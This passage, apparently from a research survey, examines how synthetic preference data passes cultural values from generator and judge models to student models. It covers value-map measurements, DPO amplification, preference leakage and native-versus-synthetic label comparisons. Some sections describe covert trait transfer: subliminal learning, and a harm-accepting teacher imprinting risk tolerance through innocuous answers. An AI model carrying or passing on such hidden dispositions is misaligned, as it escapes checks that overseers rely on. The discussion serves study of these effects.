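A student that copies a generator's wording, or learns from its scores, may also pick up its priorities. This matters because strong models, at least in English, seem to share a lean towards values most common in rich Western countries. How much of that lean reaches a student depends on how the developer builds the preference pairs and how far training goes.

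### Where models fall on a map of values

Researchers usually measure a model's cultural lean with the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which uses surveys of residents to place countries on two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. In 2024, Tao and colleagues asked five GPT models ten of the survey questions and placed the answers on a map of 107 countries. The models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and the researchers attributed this to the training data.

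Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in its self-expressive half. Their positions were split on the traditional-secular axis, with four on the traditional side and GPT-4o close to the middle. The map is therefore better evidence of a shared lean towards personal autonomy than towards secularism.

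The replication also measured how much of each result was noise:

noise-to-signal ratio = (s₁ + s₂) / s₃

Here s₁ is how much a model's answer varies across repeats of the same question, s₂ is how much it varies across 30 versions of the instructions, and s₃ is how much the average answers differ between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, so noise exceeded the differences between models in those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved some models a long way on the map, in one case by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

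Noise on this scale undermines claims about a particular model's position, for instance that it is closer to one country than to another. It matters less for the shared lean, because random errors would have scattered the models on both sides. But the survey could have introduced an error that all ten share. Every question was in English, even for models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers, and Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the lean may reflect the ten-question English survey as much as the training data. Most of the twelve models were also small, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. Answering a multiple-choice question about abortion is also a different task from replying to a grieving user.

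Cultural bias of this kind can enter a preference dataset through the questions, the candidate answers, the choice between them, and the filtering.

### Which questions are asked

Training affects only some of the student's values, and the prompts determine which. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found an example in Starling, an open chat model tuned with a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. The resulting order was close to American opinion. Among countries that Gallup had asked US adults to rate, the rank correlation was 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll.

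However, the chat model kept a ranking of countries close to its base model's and did not adopt this order. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the reward model had no influence here because such questions did not come up during tuning.

A judge's bias on a subject may therefore do no harm if no prompt covers that subject, but good local judgment would have no effect there either. If a prompt set built from a university catalogue contains nothing about marriage or funerals, the student's answers about them will probably still reflect the text it was trained on earlier, much of which is English for most models.

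### Which answers are offered

Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues compared what people want from a chat model with what models write. They prepared three answers to each of 60 everyday prompts, on subjects such as travel and writing help. For most prompts, two answers represented opposite ends of one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and the third was balanced. About 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India each saw 20 of the prompts in a local language and chose their favourite among the three answers and a default answer from Llama 3.3. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to classify those answers. GPT-4o was right 80 to 91% of the time on answers with known labels.

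People in all five countries varied widely on both axes, with the typical person near the middle. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. Many Americans were outside this range too. The models match only part of Western opinion, so "Western" describes their lean only loosely.

In 60 to 80% of cases, none of a model's four answers fell at the traditional or survival end. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help. The models could write such answers when asked, though. Ordinary sampling produced at least one traditional answer in 15% of sets on average, but asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

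Local annotators cannot fix this problem alone, since they can only choose among the answers they get. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training models towards each end of the two axes. Four tuning methods, including DPO, made little progress when the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models. Using many generators, as the Chinese project did with 65 models, may therefore add less variety in values than one would expect from their number.

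The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. We therefore can't assume that a generator writing directly in Assamese or Irish has the same lean as it does in English. Answers translated from English, however, keep the English lean.

### Which answer is chosen

Even when the judge can choose between a religious and a secular reply, its instructions rarely specify which is better. Criteria such as helpfulness and clarity don't establish whether a prayer helps a grieving person, so the choice depends on what the judge learned elsewhere. Such learned preferences can be quite specific. Starling's reward model, for example, reflects an American view of other countries.

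Using several judges may not solve this. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measured how closely reward models' scores matched the opinions of demographic groups. The groups ranked in a similar order for all the models, so a panel of such models would share much of the same bias.

### What filters remove

Developers discard examples that look faulty, including refusals, low-scoring texts and texts in the wrong language. Refusals cluster on subjects where cultures differ, so a developer who discards them may end up with few preference pairs on those subjects. In the 2026 survey, Llama 3.1 8B refused to say whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified, however the question was worded. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused a question about national pride.

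Language filters can also remove more than intended. Ryan and colleagues found that UltraChat, an instruction dataset, was 99.9% English and contained no Bengali, apparently because of strict filtering. The dataset for the chat model Tülu was also meant to be English, but 13.1% of it was in other languages. Training on the Tülu dataset improved reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, while the model trained on UltraChat became significantly worse at answering questions in six of the nine. These tests measured language ability, not values, but they show that text a developer regards as noise can have a large effect on a model.

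Filtering can introduce a bias that no individual example contains. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers passed a bias to a student just by selecting pairs from an existing preference dataset.

### Why more pairs do not help

More labels can make up for a judge's random errors, but not for a consistent lean. Suppose 70% of speakers prefer the religious reply, A, to the secular one, B, and a judge reverses a random speaker's choice with probability ε. The share of labels in favour of A is then

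(1 − ε) · 0.7 + ε · 0.3

With ε at 0.2, this is 62%, and A keeps its majority for any ε below 0.5.

Now suppose the judge is biased toward B and picks it 60% of the time. The estimated share for A will probably be between 30 and 50% after 100 labels, and between 39 and 41% after 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate more precise, but it is still about 30 points below the share among speakers. With 100 labels from randomly chosen speakers, the estimate would probably be between 61 and 79%, which is less precise but correctly shows that speakers prefer A.

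### How DPO can turn a majority into near-unanimity

DPO can also exaggerate whatever majority it finds in the labels. If the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, the formula for the best possible tuned model reduces to

odds of A against B = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the share of labels that favour A and β is the price of moving away from the reference model. With β at 1, the tuned model writes the two replies in the same proportions as the labels. With β at 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power.

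| Source of the labels | Share in the labels | Share after tuning, β = 1 | Share after tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local speakers | 70% for A | 70% A | 99.98% A (about 4,780 to 1) |
| Local speakers, 20% of labels reversed at random | 62% for A | 62% A | 99.3% A (about 134 to 1) |
| Judge with its own preference | 60% for B | 60% B | 98.3% B (about 58 to 1) |

Because β is low, the judge's modest preference for B produces a student that almost never offers the reply most speakers want. Perfect local labels would fix this, but at the same β the student would offer secular comfort, which 30% of speakers prefer, only about once in 4,800 replies.

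In practice, training doesn't reach this optimum, because developers train for a limited number of steps and the student has to fit thousands of different pairs with the same parameters. Most synthetic datasets also have only one label per pair. With one label, the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the probabilities of its two responses move further apart, so the outcome depends on when training ends.

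In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how far ordinary training moves a model's values. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and asked them 550 questions at intervals on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Instruction tuning had a larger effect than DPO. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chat models, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. DPO on UltraFeedback then shifted the answers on immigration, abortion and climate change by at most 13 points.

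The researchers attribute DPO's small effect to the preference pairs. In UltraFeedback, the chosen and rejected answers usually express similar values, so a model can learn little about values from the difference between them. When the researchers built pairs whose answers expressed different values, preference tuning changed the models' positions more. A local preference dataset with such contrasts could therefore have a strong effect, and whether that effect is good or bad would depend on who chose the answers.

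Bhatia and colleagues suspect that models trained on WildChat became more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Models trained on Alpaca, another synthetic dataset, more often expressed support. If they are right, a generator can pass on its stance through instruction data, before preference tuning begins.

### Experiments on inherited traits

Several experiments have tested inheritance directly, but most concern traits other than culture. In an early one, *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) trained three student models on answers from Llama 2 7B and Mixtral to 52,000 neutral instructions. The students changed in ways one would not expect from the instructions. Training Llama 2 13B on the 7B model's answers, for example, raised its disability bias score from 7.7% to 13.9%. But students did not always become more like their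 teachers, and some became less biased after learning from a more biased model. A developer therefore can't predict a student's values just by measuring the generator's.

The students' preferences also changed. As judges, they agreed more with the models that had taught them, by up to 13%. Mixtral's agreement with human judgments fell by 10 points after it learned from the weaker Llama model. A student that later serves as a judge could therefore pass on preferences it acquired from its generator.

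Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that this kind of relationship also distorts evaluation. They trained one student on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Gemini 1.5, then had both generators judge both students. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate according to its own teacher exceeds its average win rate across both judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its teacher and 40% according to the other judge, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The average score was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning but only 5.2% with DPO.

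This comparison suggests that DPO is safer, but the setups also differed in the generators' role. They wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning but only chose between existing ones for the DPO version. The effect was also close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it depends on the models involved. Rewriting the answers to remove the teacher's style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the effect seems to come from style and format. The study therefore leaves open whether cultural values passed to the students. Judges favoured their own students most on subjective questions, so a developer who evaluates a student with the model that generated its data may easily miss values the two share.

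### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A generator can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the original experiments, researchers told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. Students trained only on the numbers became more likely to name that animal as their favourite. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge's choices alone can also pass on an unrelated trait, though some traits transferred better than others.

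Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the context. Before training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, one student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. Afterward, it did so in 50.4% of answers when it received the same background instructions as in training, but only 12.9% when it received none. An effect that depends on such details seems unlikely to explain a broad cultural lean.

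In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found a more robust effect under more realistic conditions. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm more readily when a goal conflicts with people's safety, and another to accept it less readily. Both versions then answered ordinary science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all versions of the teacher could answer correctly. They trained students from other model families, as well as an older Qwen model, on these answers and tested how often the students avoided harm in simulated workplace decisions.

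In a second experiment, the students generated their own answers to knowledge questions, and the teacher only scored those answers by the probability it assigned to them.

| Student | What the teacher supplied | Harm avoided, cautious teacher | Harm avoided, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Answers | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Answers | 51.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Scores only | 35.8% | 28.4% |
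| Granite 4.1 8B | Scores only | 42.5% | 33.4% |

The gap was smaller when the teacher supplied only scores, but it remained. In the Norwegian experiment, a student that trained on its own answers kept its natural wording despite a clumsy judge. Tang and Yen's result suggests that this kind of training protects the student's wording better than it keeps out the judge's priorities. The comparison is imperfect because their teachers scored every word, which conveys far more information than one label per pair.

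All the training answers were correct, so checking them for correctness would not have caught the problem. Rewriting them with another model did not remove it either. A substantial part of the effect came from about 2% of the words, those at which the two teachers would have continued differently. Most of these words looked ordinary. When the researchers excluded them from training, the gap between the two Granite students shrank by 59%, and that between the Qwen students by 29%. Later preference tuning made students of the harm-accepting teacher more cautious, but not as cautious as students of the original model after the same tuning. If cultural values behave the same way, tuning on local preference data may not fully undo what a student learned from synthetic instruction data.

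That remains a guess. The researchers deliberately gave their teachers opposite dispositions, and a second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, had weaker and less consistent effects. Using two teachers with different cultural values would test the concern here more directly.

### Experiments on culture

Ryan and colleagues studied cultural opinion by comparing models before and after tuning. They used 245 survey questions that people in the US, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. For each country, they measured how closely a model's probabilities for the possible answers matched people's answers. Before tuning, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. After tuning, it was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. It was already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and tuning widened the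 gap from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. All the tuned models they tested shifted toward American opinion relative to Nigerian, Jordanian and Chinese opinion, but they did not all shift in the same direction relative to Brazilian, German or Australian opinion.

Three of the four final chat models had learned from GPT-4's feedback, which fits the idea that a generator passes on its opinions. But the fourth, Llama 2 Chat, had learned from human feedback and also shifted. The cause may be something the datasets have in common, such as their mostly English prompts, rather than the use of AI labels. The researchers used models that others had already released, so they could not vary one factor at a time. The shifts were also small, and the models are now several generations old.

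Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested reward models instead. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts in ten languages and covers cultural knowledge, values, safety and figurative language such as idioms. Each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. A strong model wrote the right answer using reference material about the culture in question, and models wrote the wrong answers from material about other cultures. Three annotators checked the answers to a sample of 200 prompts per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time.

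The best judge, the open model Qwen3-235B, was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Its scores ranged from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. GPT-4.1 reached 75.9%. Values were the hardest of the four areas and safety the easiest, and judges generally did worse in languages with fewer resources.

The researchers also tested what affected the judges' scores by taking answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures and either changing the central cultural fact or making a superficial change, such as removing the name of the culture, rephrasing a sentence or switching the language. The best judges' scores changed most when the fact changed, while weaker judges' scores changed more with the superficial edits. A student that learned from a weaker judge could raise its score by naming the culture more often, without giving better advice to people in that culture.

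Zhang, Chen and colleagues tuned the same starting model with each of 17 reward models, then tested the resulting students on cultural tasks. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the students' results, while their scores on M-RewardBench, which uses translated English pairs, explained less than 10%. This is good evidence that a reward model's ability to judge cultural content affects what its student learns, and that a general reward-model benchmark doesn't measure that ability.

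The link is less certain for values, because the student tests mostly measured cultural knowledge and GPT-4o graded the open-ended ones. CARB's questions about values come from the World Values Survey, but GPT-4o translated them from English. Each question has only one right answer, so a judge can get a perfect score without reflecting how opinion divides within a country. In the example of the grieving user, a judge that always chose the religious reply would get a perfect score, though three speakers in ten would prefer the other one.

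## Preferences of native speakers compared with synthetic data

The most direct test of whether synthetic preferences can replace native ones is to train the same model on each and compare. Guo and colleagues came close to doing this with CARE, their dataset of rated answers in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Native preferences usually worked better than translated synthetic ones, but the questions in the datasets also covered different topics. None of the three languages is low-resource in the sense used here, and the evidence from low-resource languages is more fragmentary.

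### How native speakers built CARE

The team began with questions people had written for instruction tuning and removed generic ones, such as how many hearts an octopus has. In Aya, the largest collection, this left 1,324 of 4,909 Chinese questions but only 457 of 14,210 Arabic ones. The team then hand-translated items from English tests of cultural knowledge, and native speakers with experience abroad wrote about 650 new questions. They searched social media for ideas, using phrases like "culture shock", because people rarely write down customs they take for granted.

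The final set has 3,490 questions, including 1,245 about other cultures, such as those of Germany and the US. They fall into five categories: cultural entities (such as historical figures and foods), opinions, social norms, everyday common sense, and literacy (proverbs, slang and literature).

Nine models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, answered every question. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers ranked the answers and rated each from 1 to 10. To measure agreement, the team had nine more native speakers each rate the answers to 75 questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese.

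This agreement is very high for a matter of preference, and the instructions help explain it. Raters compared each answer with a reference answer for accuracy, relevance and detail, and had to score any answer containing wrong information below 6. The team also left out highly controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. Even the opinion questions have fairly factual answers. For example, the reference answer to whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many don't.

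Native speakers also reported that they could answer 71% of the questions in Chinese, 74% in Arabic and 63% in Japanese without looking anything up, but only 20% for Arabic literacy. When raters don't know the answer, their score mostly reflects how well a text matches the reference. CARE therefore measures cultural knowledge and manners better than values. Performance can differ between these areas, since judges in the CARB benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, did worst on values.

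The trained models were tested on 150 held-out questions per language, 30 from each category. GPT-4o read each answer alongside the reference and scored it from 1 to 10. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native speakers' ratings, about as high as the correlation between two sets of native raters. This makes GPT-4o a reasonable scorer for this test and suggests that it could also have rated the training answers if it had been given the human-written references.

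### Native preferences against translated ones

For each training question in CARE, Guo and colleagues paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one and tuned four models with DPO. They did the same with existing machine translations of UltraFeedback pairs and with HelpSteer3, which has human labels but general questions. They also tried MAPO, which used CARE's questions but derived preferences from how closely the model's own answers matched its English answer.

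| Student and language | Before tuning | CARE | Translated UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | MAPO on CARE's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Chinese | 6.49 | 6.90 | 6.38 | 6.13 | 6.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Chinese | 7.29 | 7.61 | 7.55 | 7.00 | 7.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 3.78 | 4.89 | 4.16 | 3.28 | 4.75 |
| Mistral 7B, Chinese | 3.53 | 3.61 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Arabic | 5.33 | 5.85 | 5.77 | – | 5.76 |
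| Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic | 4.62 | 5.06 | 4.85 | – | 4.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.88 | – | 4.11 |
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 2.11 | 2.39 | 2.22 | – | 2.33 |

CARE scored higher than translated UltraFeedback in seven of the eight cases and the same for Llama in Arabic. Its average lead was 0.40 points in Chinese and 0.11 in Arabic. Many of these differences are too small to interpret individually, because sampling error on 150 questions is about 0.3 points either way if two models' scores on the same question typically differ by about 2 points. CARE's lead exceeds this margin for Gemma and Llama in Chinese, but not for any model in Arabic.

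The Japanese results favour CARE more consistently. The only translated Japanese set was OpenOrca, whose 12,900 pairs are labelled on the assumption that GPT-4's answer is always better than Llama's. Training on it lowered the scores of all four models, while training on CARE's 757 questions raised the scores of three and left Mistral's unchanged. In Arabic, CARE was about a third the size of the translated sets. In Chinese, it had 1,513 training questions against 1,700 UltraFeedback pairs, so its success there doesn't show that a few native preferences work as well as many synthetic ones.

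CARE's gains were also modest compared with other ways of improving the answers. Telling Qwen that it was a native Chinese person familiar with the culture raised its Chinese score from 7.29 to 7.94, more than any of the training did, but the same instruction slightly lowered Gemma's Chinese score. Preference tuning added little where a model lacked the knowledge it needed. Mistral, for example, started at 3.03 on questions about Chinese entities and got worse after tuning.

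Training a model to imitate native-written answers worked less well. When Guo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on CARE's reference answers, Qwen's Chinese score fell to 5.40. They conclude that human preferences are more valuable than human demonstrations. The score may also have fallen because many of the references are a single sentence, while detailed answers score higher.

### Whether the judges or the questions made the difference

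CARE and UltraFeedback differ in who judged the answers and in what the questions were about. A model might do better after training on CARE because native speakers chose the answers, or because the training questions covered Chinese food and manners.

HelpSteer3 shows that human judgment alone does not make preference data useful. Training on it lowered the Chinese scores of three models and raised only Mistral's, by 0.15 points. It has about 1,100 Chinese pairs, somewhat fewer than CARE, but even a small set of useful pairs should not lower scores.

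Guo and colleagues also varied the subject of the questions while keeping native raters. They trained Llama on equal numbers of pairs about the local culture, foreign cultures, or both. Foreign pairs alone gave the worst results on the local culture, and an even mix gave the best. The choice of subject changed the average by about 0.2 points in Chinese and 0.5 in Arabic. These differences are comparable to CARE's lead over UltraFeedback, so the choice of questions could account for much of that lead.

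MAPO provides a rough test of the opposite case, in which the questions stay the same and the preferences come from a machine. CARE's labels did better in nine of twelve cases, counting the Japanese ones, and MAPO did better in three. On average, CARE was ahead by about 0.1 points. We can use MAPO to split CARE's lead over UltraFeedback into two parts:

CARE − UltraFeedback = (CARE − MAPO) + (MAPO − UltraFeedback)

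The first bracket compares native with machine preferences on the same questions. The second compares local with general questions when no native speaker judged either set. In Chinese, the lead of 0.52 for Gemma splits into 0.56 for the judges and −0.04 for the questions, while the lead of 0.73 for Llama splits into 0.13 and 0.59 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). For Gemma, the lead therefore seems to come from the judges, while for Llama it seems to come mostly from the questions.

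The split is only approximate, because MAPO also changed the answers. The student wrote the text in MAPO's pairs, while CARE's answers come from nine models, several of them much stronger. Still, a method with an English standard came surprisingly close on questions about Arab, Chinese and Japanese culture. The result makes more sense if the test mostly rewards facts and detail, which are the same in any language, and it gives little reason to expect the same for values.

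### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would keep the prompts, answer pairs, starting model and training settings the same, and change only the person or model choosing the better answer. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind, though not for a low-resource language. It compares training on human labels with training on labels based on a model's scores. On the pairs where the two sets of labels disagreed, the model-based labels produced better results. This is a reason not to assume that human labels are always better, but it also matters who evaluates the trained models, because an AI evaluator may prefer a model trained on AI labels.

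Comparing native speakers' labels with a judge's depends on the pairs where they disagree, because pairs with the same label contribute equally to the DPO loss in both training sets. If native speakers and the judge agree on 80% of 1,500 pairs, the training sets differ in only 300 labels. CARE's own pairs would make a poor test because they contrast the best-rated and worst-rated of many answers, so a good judge would probably reproduce nearly all the labels. Pairs of answers with closer ratings would be more informative.

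Two more training sets would make the results easier to interpret. One would have labels from a second group of native speakers, to show how much the result changes when only the people change. The other would have random labels, to show the effect of training on the same texts without any real preference. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison with general questions to separate the effect of the judges from that of the questions.

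Native speakers who had not labelled the training data would then compare the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. They would need to rate natural wording, usefulness and fit with local values separately, because a single overall rating could hide a loss on one of them. Researchers would need about 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, but only about 200 for a win rate of 60%. At the Norwegian annotators' pace of 3 to 4 minutes per comparison, 800 would take 40 to 53 hours. For values, the comparisons would have to come from many people, and researchers would also have to check whether the model's answers vary as people's opinions do.

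Such a test could be run in Indonesian, because IndoPref, by Wiyono and colleagues, already contains native speakers' choices between pairs of model answers. A team would need to collect a model judge's choices on the same pairs, train a student model on each set of labels, and recruit other native speakers to compare the two students' answers.

### The missing comparison in low-resource languages

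No published study appears to have trained the same model on native speakers' labels and synthetic labels for the same pairs in a low-resource language. In the Bashkir study, Arabov and Khaybullina had native speakers and model judges score the same texts, but they didn't train models on the two sets of scores.

Comparisons are scarce partly because teams turn to synthetic preferences when they have none from native speakers. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), for example, the student model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them to produce more than 12,000 preference pairs. The team collected no human preference labels because it lacked the resources.

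*Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) found no preference dataset for Basque and used a machine translation of UltraFeedback. People evaluated the resulting models, which shows how well the translated pairs worked but not whether preferences from native speakers would have worked better.

Even less data was available for Wolof, which has about 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal. For *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) could collect only 13 million tokens (words or parts of words) of raw Wolof text. They taught their models the language mainly through instruction tuning, then applied DPO to strengthen general assistant behaviour while retaining the models' Wolof ability. Of the 233,804 preference pairs used for DPO, about 98% were in English and none were in Wolof.

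### Stories in Javanese and Sundanese

Javanese has more than 80 million speakers and Sundanese about 32 million, but both have few resources for training models. *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) compares three sources of short stories in these languages. Each story has four sentences followed by a correct ending and an incorrect one. The two endings resemble a preference pair, except that one is wrong rather than just less popular.

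Six models each wrote 1,000 stories in Javanese and 1,000 in Sundanese on topics such as weddings, farming and death. Google Translate translated another 1,000 into each language from Indonesian. Native speakers wrote 600 in each language, of which 529 in Javanese and 595 in Sundanese passed a check by a second speaker. These native stories served as test data, not training data.

Two native speakers per language then rated 50 stories from each source. The table shows the share that both raters considered correct and the share that both considered culturally relevant. The last column shows how often XLM-R, a small multilingual model, chose the right ending after training on stories from that source.

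| Source | Correct, Sundanese / Javanese | Culturally relevant, Sundanese / Javanese | XLM-R's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% / 96% | 96% / 68% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86% / 92% | 92% / 74% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% / 54% | 70% / 44% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42% / 76% | 78% / 54% | 56.6% |
| Translation | 100% / 100% | 14% / 18% | 69.4% |
| Native speakers | 100% / 100% | 96% / 66% | Not used for training |

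The two best models matched native writers on cultural relevance, within the error of a 50-story sample, but made more mistakes and wrote less fluently. By contrast, raters found the translations fluent and correct but seldom culturally relevant. However, the raters saw translations that native speakers had corrected and adapted, while XLM-R was trained on uncorrected ones.

The raters' judgments did not reliably predict how useful the stories were for training. The raters considered only about half of Llama's stories correct, yet XLM-R did about as well when trained on them as on GPT-4o's. The researchers also trained a filter on native speakers' ratings of 600 stories and used it to reduce the six models' 12,000 stories to 1,220. XLM-R's accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 70.4% with the smaller set, although the filter was right only 68% of the time.

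As with CARE, differences in topic complicate the comparison. The native speakers and the models wrote about the same list of topics, while the translations kept the topics of the Indonesian stories. On test stories by native speakers, training on model-written data worked better than training on translations. On translated test stories, training on translations worked as well or better. Pranida and colleagues attribute this to the overlap in topics.

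They also trained an Indonesian language model to write the endings itself. In both languages, endings from the model trained on translations shared more words with the native endings than those from the model trained on Claude's stories. But people slightly preferred the endings from the model trained on Claude's stories. A developer relying on word overlap would therefore have chosen the translations as training data. Neither test shows how much better a model trained on native stories would have been.

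### Urdu versions of English tests

Urdu has more than 230 million speakers but little data for preference tuning. For *Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026), six native speakers, all undergraduates from Pakistani universities, adapted three English datasets covering helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. For each of 17,846 items, they decided whether it could be translated as it was, needed adapting to Pakistan, or made no sense there. To adapt an item, they might change "John" to "Ali" or American driving rules to Pakistani ones. A translation model then produced the Urdu, which the annotators corrected with the help of the government's official dictionary.

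The annotators judged that 85% of the items needed only translation. The share was lower for honesty, where about a third of the questions depended on Western facts or settings. This helps a developer decide where to spend native speakers' time, but the categories concern names, institutions and facts more than values. The secular reply to the grieving user mentions nothing specifically Western, so it would probably count as directly translatable.

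To test helpfulness, Hashmat and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare models' answers with reference answers in the same language.

| Model | Items needing only translation, English / Urdu | Items adapted to Pakistan, English / Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% / 13.5% | 17.3% / 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.2% / 30.1% | 28.5% / 19.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.4% / 37.5% | 36.2% / 22.1% |

All three models won less often in Urdu. The drop was larger on the adapted items, which the researchers see as evidence that the main problem is cultural. But there were only 335 adapted items, and Llama's extra drop is the only one clearly larger than chance would explain. The AI judge could also have affected the results if it reads Urdu less well than English.

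DeepSeek's overall win rate was 34.6% in English, 29.3% on Urdu edited by native speakers and 26.2% on unedited machine translation. The editing therefore recovered about a third of the gap between English and machine-translated Urdu. It changed both the wording and the content, so we can't tell which change helped more.

The harmlessness result is harder to interpret. A classifier marked 74% of the English answers as unsafe and 89% of the Urdu ones, and Hashmat and colleagues attribute the increase to how models behave in Urdu. But the classifier scored answers already in the dataset, not new ones written by a model in Urdu, so the difference must come from the translation, the adaptation or the classifier. In a check of 300 inputs, the classifier agreed with people on 88% of Urdu texts and 92% of English ones.

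Pak3H contains no native preference labels and leaves training on its data to future work. It shows that native editing changes the outcome of a test, but a model trained on edited preference pairs might gain more or less than these figures suggest.

### When readers prefer the model's answer

All these comparisons treat native speakers' choices as the standard to match. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) studied the morals that readers draw from stories in 14 languages, including Arabic and Swedish. They found a case in which following native speakers' choices would lose some of what those speakers think. None of the 14 languages is low-resource in the sense used here, but the problem could arise in any language.

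The study used one novel from a country associated with each language and translated its Wikipedia plot summary into all the other languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a short moral, 588 in total. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

The researchers then showed new readers pairs of morals for five of the stories and asked which better captured a lesson of each story. They collected 210 judgments for each type of comparison. Readers preferred GPT-4o's moral to a person's, even when that person had read the same story and came from the reader's own culture. They slightly preferred human morals from their own culture to those from another culture.

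Yet the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. Wu and Piper measured similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. Morals by people writing in different languages averaged 0.42, while GPT-4o's averaged 0.68 and Gemini's 0.57. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. The models also favoured widely shared values such as security and benevolence. When GPT-4o labelled the values in each moral, it found none of ten common values in 36% of the human morals, but in under 3% of the models'. The exact percentages are less reliable, because when Gemini did the labelling, it found none of these values in only 5% of the human morals.

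The variety missing from the model's answers comes mostly from differences between individuals. People writing in the same language were barely more alike than people writing in different ones, and the difference of about 0.01 could be due to chance. The comparison is also between one model answering in 14 languages and at least 14 different people, who would naturally vary more. But synthetic datasets often use one model to generate many answers, so the loss of variety still matters to developers.

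On average, GPT-4o's moral was also closer to any one person's moral than another speaker's was. Wu and Piper suggest that large models produce something near the average of many human answers. Such a moral may appeal a little to most readers, even if few would have written it. A developer who turned these choices into preference pairs would often mark GPT-4o's moral as chosen and a native speaker's as rejected. The student model would then learn a narrower range of morals than the native speakers wrote, even though native speakers supplied every label.

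## Synthetic data made to represent a particular culture

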